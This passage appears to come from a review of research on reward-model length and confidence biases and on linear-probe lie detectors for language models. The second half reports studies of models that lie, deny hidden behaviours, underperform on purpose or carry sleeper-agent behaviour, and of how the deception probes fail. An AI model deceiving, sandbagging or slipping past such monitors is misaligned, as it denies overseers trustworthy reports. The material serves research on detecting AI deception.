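It is plausible, but less certain, that reliance moved from length to confidence. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, so a confident tone raises an answer's score. But a chatbot under pressure to be brief may also drop caveats and useful reasoning just to save space. Repeating the experiment with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence would help separate the two explanations.

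The paper's theory explains why the same correction can have different effects on different chatbots. In the idealised form of this training, the new share of each response is proportional to its old share multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β controls how closely the chatbot must stay to its starting behaviour. If β is 1 and the reward model gives 1 point for length and 1 for confidence, the share of a long, confident response grows by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, relative to a response that has neither feature but is otherwise rewarded equally.

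Suppose half of a chatbot's responses are long and hesitant and the other half are short and confident. Length and confidence each earn one point, so both kinds of response score the same and training changes nothing. If the developers remove the reward for length, only the short, confident responses earn a point, and their share rises from 50% to 73%. In a second hypothetical chatbot, length and confidence are unrelated, and training raises the share of confident responses to 73% whether or not length earns a reward.

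Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They construct four starting chatbots for which the same corrected reward model gives identical results on any fixed set of test responses, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. But after training, one chatbot improves without picking up another bias, one improves but picks up another bias, one picks up another bias without improving, and one gets worse. The proof shows that such cases can exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

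According to a second theorem, testers can tell the four outcomes apart if they compare the chatbots trained with and without the correction, and measure true quality and every relevant unwanted feature. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes, and true quality is usually the hardest thing to measure. The practical advice is still useful: testers should train a chatbot with the corrected reward model and check its confidence and sycophancy as well as its length. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

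A reward model can still be biased by length after a correction that appears to remove the bias. One published method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of requests. But among responses to the same request, four of the five reward models then preferred shorter ones, and in three of these the correlation was stronger than before the correction. A chatbot's training depends on comparisons between responses to the same request, so the overall correlation can be misleading.

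Correcting several cues together is one way to limit substitution. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) add two terms to the pairwise loss. The first subtracts an amount from the difference in scores, and this amount is largest when the two responses are alike in length, tone and other listed features. This raises the loss on pairs whose responses the listed features barely distinguish, and so gives those pairs more influence on training. The second term penalises any correlation between the reward and a listed feature. Ye and colleagues report better accuracy on unfamiliar preference data, but developers still have to list the features, and the penalty applies even when a feature reflects quality.

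### Training on ties

Instead of making the longer response lose, developers can add pairs in which length makes no difference. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, define a *tie* as two responses that are equally good but differ in an unwanted feature. Each response counts as the winner half the time. If *m* is the difference between their scores, the loss is

−½ [log σ(*m*) + log σ(−*m*)]

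This loss is lowest when *m* is zero. The gradient pushing the scores together is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), which is also zero at that point, so ties reduce a preference without reversing it.

The 70% example shows how ties differ from the reversed pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. In that example, the longer response wins 700 of 1,000 pairs. Adding 400 pairs in which it always loses brings its share of wins to half and the bonus to zero. Adding 1,000 such pairs instead brings the share to 35% and the bonus to −0.62, so the model prefers short responses. Adding 1,000 ties instead gives a share of 60% and a bonus of 0.41. More ties would shrink the bonus further but never make it negative. Ties are therefore safer when nobody knows how strong the original bias is, though reducing the bias with them may take many more pairs.

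Moya and colleagues study how to choose the most useful ties. They analyze a method that trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs, using the same form of loss but an implied reward instead of a separate reward model. They assume that this reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Earlier theoretical work with similar assumptions showed that collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove reliance on an unwanted feature, but adding ties reduces it.

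A tie has no effect on training if the model already gives both responses the same score. Under a further assumption about how the unwanted features vary, Moya and colleagues prove that when only the scores are visible and the amount of added data is small, the best ties to pick are those with the largest score differences. In their experiments with language models, ties selected by their rules reduced reliance on unwanted features about as much as a larger number of randomly selected ties.

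The method depends on the two responses being equally good. Moya and colleagues make ties by altering the preferred response in a way that should leave its quality roughly unchanged. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* produced its length pairs similarly, by instructing GPT-4o to change only the length. But when a majority of the human judges preferred one response, it was the shorter one about two-thirds of the time. Training on those pairs as ties would teach a model to ignore that preference.

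## Lie detectors trained on honest and dishonest examples

A reward model scores a response by its text. The text may not reveal whether a language model is lying, so researchers also train detectors on the model's internal state. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word fragment. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation at one layer by a weight and adds up the results:

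score = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*z*ₙ + *b*

The *z*s are the activations. Training a lie detector means choosing the weights *v* and the constant *b* so that the score is positive for dishonest examples and negative for honest ones. Such a probe takes almost no compute to run, and it might catch a lie that can't be detected from the text alone.

Like the classifiers in earlier sections, a probe can use anything that separates its two training sets. Suppose a researcher tells a model to be honest and it says that Paris is in France, then tells it to lie and it says that Paris is in Italy. The two examples differ in honesty, but also in the instruction, the truth of the statement and the probability of its wording. In other datasets, the role, topic or style differs too. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) lists cues that earlier probes picked up by mistake, including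 negation, the probability of the text and its style. Probes may also fail, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, when they are trained on lies that the model did not write itself.

### A horse detector trained without horses

High accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects the intended property. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke demonstrated this in *Probing the Probes* (2025), using ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. To detect horses, for example, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected horseless images that this probe had classified as horses, and trained a second probe to tell them from other horseless images.

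The second kind of probe was trained without any examples of its object, yet it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two probes for an object also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (weights that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1), compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets. Much of the ordinary probes' accuracy therefore seems to come from things that accompany the object.

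Each ordinary probe had only 100 training images and far more activations than images, so many different sets of weights would have classified them perfectly. Lie detectors trained on a few hundred sentences have the same problem.

### What earlier lie detectors trained on

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight earlier probes, which differ mainly in their training examples. The table uses descriptive names for them.

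| Probe | Honest examples | Dishonest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful AI | "Yes" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | "No" to the same question |
| Being deceptive | "Yes" to "Are you being deceptive?" | "No" to the same question |
| True statements | True statements about cities and Spanish words | False ones |
| Untruthful instruction | A fact after an instruction to be honest | The same fact after an instruction to be untruthful |
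| Dishonest instruction | As above | As above, with the word "dishonest" |
| Incentive | Honest replies by a character with a reason to tell the truth | Deceptive replies by a character with a reason to deceive |
| Did you lie | The model's answer to "Did you lie?" after an honest reply | Its answer after a dishonest reply |
| DolusChat | Replies that repeat information in the prompt | Replies to the same prompts that contradict it |

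The smallest training sets contain one question with two answers, while DolusChat has 129,776 responses. "Being deceptive" treats "No" as the dishonest answer because that labeling worked better in its developers' tests.

The two instruction probes use the same true statement in both sets, so they can learn only from the effect of the instruction. The "true statements" probe varies the truth of the statement without any instruction to lie. In the "did you lie" data from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the instruction and the truth of the reply change together. DolusChat keeps the prompt fixed, so a detector can't infer the label from the prompt alone.

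### Playing a flat-earther

A model can state a falsehood without intending to deceive, for example when it plays someone who believes it. To study this, von Klinski and colleagues gave three language models 15 roles, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. For each role, they used about 100 yes/no questions on which the character's beliefs conflict with the facts. When one model played a conspiracy theorist, it answered that the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, though as an ordinary assistant it answered that the landing was real.

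The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the answers the model consistently gives as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition because a false answer can harm a user whatever the motive. But a probe meant to detect an intention to deceive could reasonably ignore false statements the model makes while playing a sincere flat-earther. The test therefore measures whether a probe detects statements that contradict the model's usual answers, and a low score does not show that the probe fails to detect intent.

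In the first version of the test, the true answers follow the ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones follow a role prompt, so a probe could do well by recognising the prompt. In the second version, both answers follow the same role prompt, which removes this cue. The table gives each probe's AUC for rating true answers as more honest than false ones, averaged over the roles (0.5 is chance). Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, Gemma 3 has 27 billion and Gemma 4 has 31 billion.

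| Probe | Llama 3.3, different prompts | Llama 3.3, same role prompt | Gemma 3, same role prompt | Gemma 4, same role prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful AI | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Being deceptive | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| True statements, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| True statements, in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Untruthful instruction | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
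| Dishonest instruction | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Incentive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Did you lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| DolusChat | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Most of the probes did well on Llama when the prompts differed, but several fell below 0.5 when the prompt was the same, so they tended to rate true answers as less honest than false ones. Moving an answer to a prompt it wasn't written for doesn't alone explain the drop, because the "did you lie" probe scored 0.99 when the researchers put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt instead.

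Probes based on the "helpful AI" question predicted when models trained with a hidden harmful behaviour would show it, with AUCs above 0.99 in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. That result evidently does not carry over to detecting false statements that a model makes while playing a role.

Of the earlier probes, only the one trained on DolusChat scored at least 0.90 on all three models with the same role prompt. This fits the idea that training pairs should share a prompt, but DolusChat also has far more data than the other datasets. However, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that detectors trained on DolusChat almost perfectly recognised deception that a model had been told to produce, but did poorly on deception that arose without such an instruction (AUCs of 0.53 to 0.72).

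### Separating truth from obedience

von Klinski and colleagues suspected that the probes were using three properties that usually accompany true answers. They built a test for each in which the property accompanies the false answer instead.

- *Likelihood*: the model plays a game in which wrong answers earn points, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation.
- *Persona belief*: the prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree with her.
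- *Compliance*: the prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The right answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets.

On Llama, results on the first two tests varied widely between probes. On the compliance test, every earlier probe scored below 0.4 except "being deceptive", whose scores were often reversed. The probes therefore tended to rate false answers that followed the formatting rule as more honest.

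This doesn't fully explain the role-play results. DolusChat scored only 0.03 for compliance on Llama but 0.90 with the same role prompt. Obeying a rule about brackets may also affect a model's activations differently from staying in character. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but 0.17 with the same role prompt. The researchers conclude that there are probably other cues still to be found.

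They then added questions to the training examples for the chat version of the "true statements" probe, each with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the prompt says "always answer with No" and asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" goes in the honest set and "No" in the dishonest set, so the obedient answer is now the dishonest one. As in a minimal pair, the two examples share a prompt and differ only in the answer.

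The new probe scored 0.98 on Llama in both versions of the role-play test, and its compliance score rose from 0.11 to 1.00. A version without new topics did equally well, so the added type of question was probably responsible. The perfect compliance score is unsurprising because the new examples target that cue directly. The role-play result is more informative because the training data contained no roles. With the same role prompt, the new probe scored 0.90 on Gemma 3, slightly below DolusChat, and 0.99 on Gemma 4. However, the same researchers designed the tests and the probe, and other cues could still mislead it.

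### Information the probe did not use

A probe may fail in a new setting because the model's activations lack the necessary information, or because the probe's weights favour other information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) distinguished between these explanations using Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on short scenarios in which a character has a chance to lie, then tested it on three other datasets: reports by a trader who may hide insider trading, the trader's answers to direct questions about it, and a model's deliberate underperformance on some tasks.

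The probe's AUCs were 0.71, 0.87 and 0.61. Probes trained directly on each of these datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain information that distinguished deceptive responses.

The researchers next looked for that information among the *principal components* of the original training data, which are directions in the activations ordered by how much the examples vary along them. A program repeatedly chose the component among the first 100 that most improved the result on the new dataset, but it set the probe's weights using only the original scenarios. It stopped after 8 to 15 components on average.

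| Test | All activations | Components chosen with labelled test examples | Components chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The original scenarios therefore contained enough information to train a much better probe. When the probe could use all the activations, it gave more weight to directions that worked in those scenarios but not elsewhere. The language model still represents the information but the probe uses it poorly, whereas with feature suppression in image encoders, training removed information from the outputs.

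The middle column is an upper bound because the program chose the components using labelled examples from the new dataset, which developers may not have in practice. For the last column, a language model chose 19 components without seeing the new datasets. It read the original training examples at each end of a component and judged whether the contrast between them would help detect deception elsewhere. The gain on deliberate underperformance was small, and on the third dataset the original probe left little room for improvement.

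Better transfer does not prove that these components represent deception itself. The language model described one of them as a contrast between denying something and giving details, and noted that honest people also deny things. A detector that relies on this contrast might work on several deception datasets and still flag an honest denial.

### One detector or several

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train separate probes for different types of deception. They trained 2,000 instruction probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, facts, layer and word fragments used for each. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were 71.0% and 4.5%.

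They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. Across ten test datasets, a probe with the standard honest and dishonest instructions averaged an AUC of 0.689. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best type of probe for each dataset increased the average to 0.797.

The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its score on the dataset. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it was the best of the 16 probes on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a separate test for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 tests, but was among the three best probes on only eight. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps, though less reliably than that figure suggests.

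Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, because the instructions matter much more than the facts. But the instruction is the only difference between the two training sets, so changing it should have a large effect whether the probe detects intention, obedience or something else about the prompt. One of their own examples is also a reason for caution. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive when a model playing a Boeing spokesperson had been instructed to protect the company. The researchers suggest that this probe may treat honesty as deceptive when a role calls for a lie, which resembles the failures in the role-play test.

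*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports evidence for both a general signal of truthfulness and several specialised ones, which would explain why some probes transfer well between certain datasets and fail on others. It recommends training on varied data, but warns that new types of deception may still go undetected.

### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

"I don't know" is a lie if the speaker knows the answer and honest otherwise. Liars' Bench, a collection by Al Zami and colleagues of lies and honest replies from four language models, includes such cases. In one part, the models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this part are denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every denial has an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations.

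To remove this cue, the researchers compared only identically worded replies, of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They tested detectors based on the difference between a model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. At Llama's middle layer, these detectors did no better on the identical replies than randomly chosen directions could.

Al Zami and colleagues then built a different contrast from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They put the same denials after both kinds, so the wording of the reply could not distinguish the two sets. The resulting detector distinguished lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. However, a classifier that saw only the text of the questions could still tell the two kinds apart 95% of the time. A second set of more closely matched questions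 reduced this to 86%, and the detector built from it also met the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

### Model size and frontier models

The largest model in most of these experiments has 70 billion parameters. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 publicly available models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie about facts they knew, the probes did better on more capable models, but the best probe on GLM 5.1, one of the strongest models tested, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies, so guessing would give 0.5.

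The researchers also trained two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide particular behaviours and deny them when asked. The "dishonest instruction" probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, and the "did you lie" probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the fall came from the cutoff for calling a reply a lie, since the AUCs, which don't depend on a cutoff, fell less, from 0.91 and 0.87 to 0.75 for both. The developers of the "dishonest instruction" probe had earlier reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but this fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in the code that set the cutoff.

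These results do not establish how well probes work on the leading commercial models. The trillion-parameter result covers only prompted lies, and Cooney and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar probes did poorly on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Testing more models would not establish this without reliable labels. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. A model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may repeat it without any belief either way. In both cases, a detector could be right not to flag the statement.
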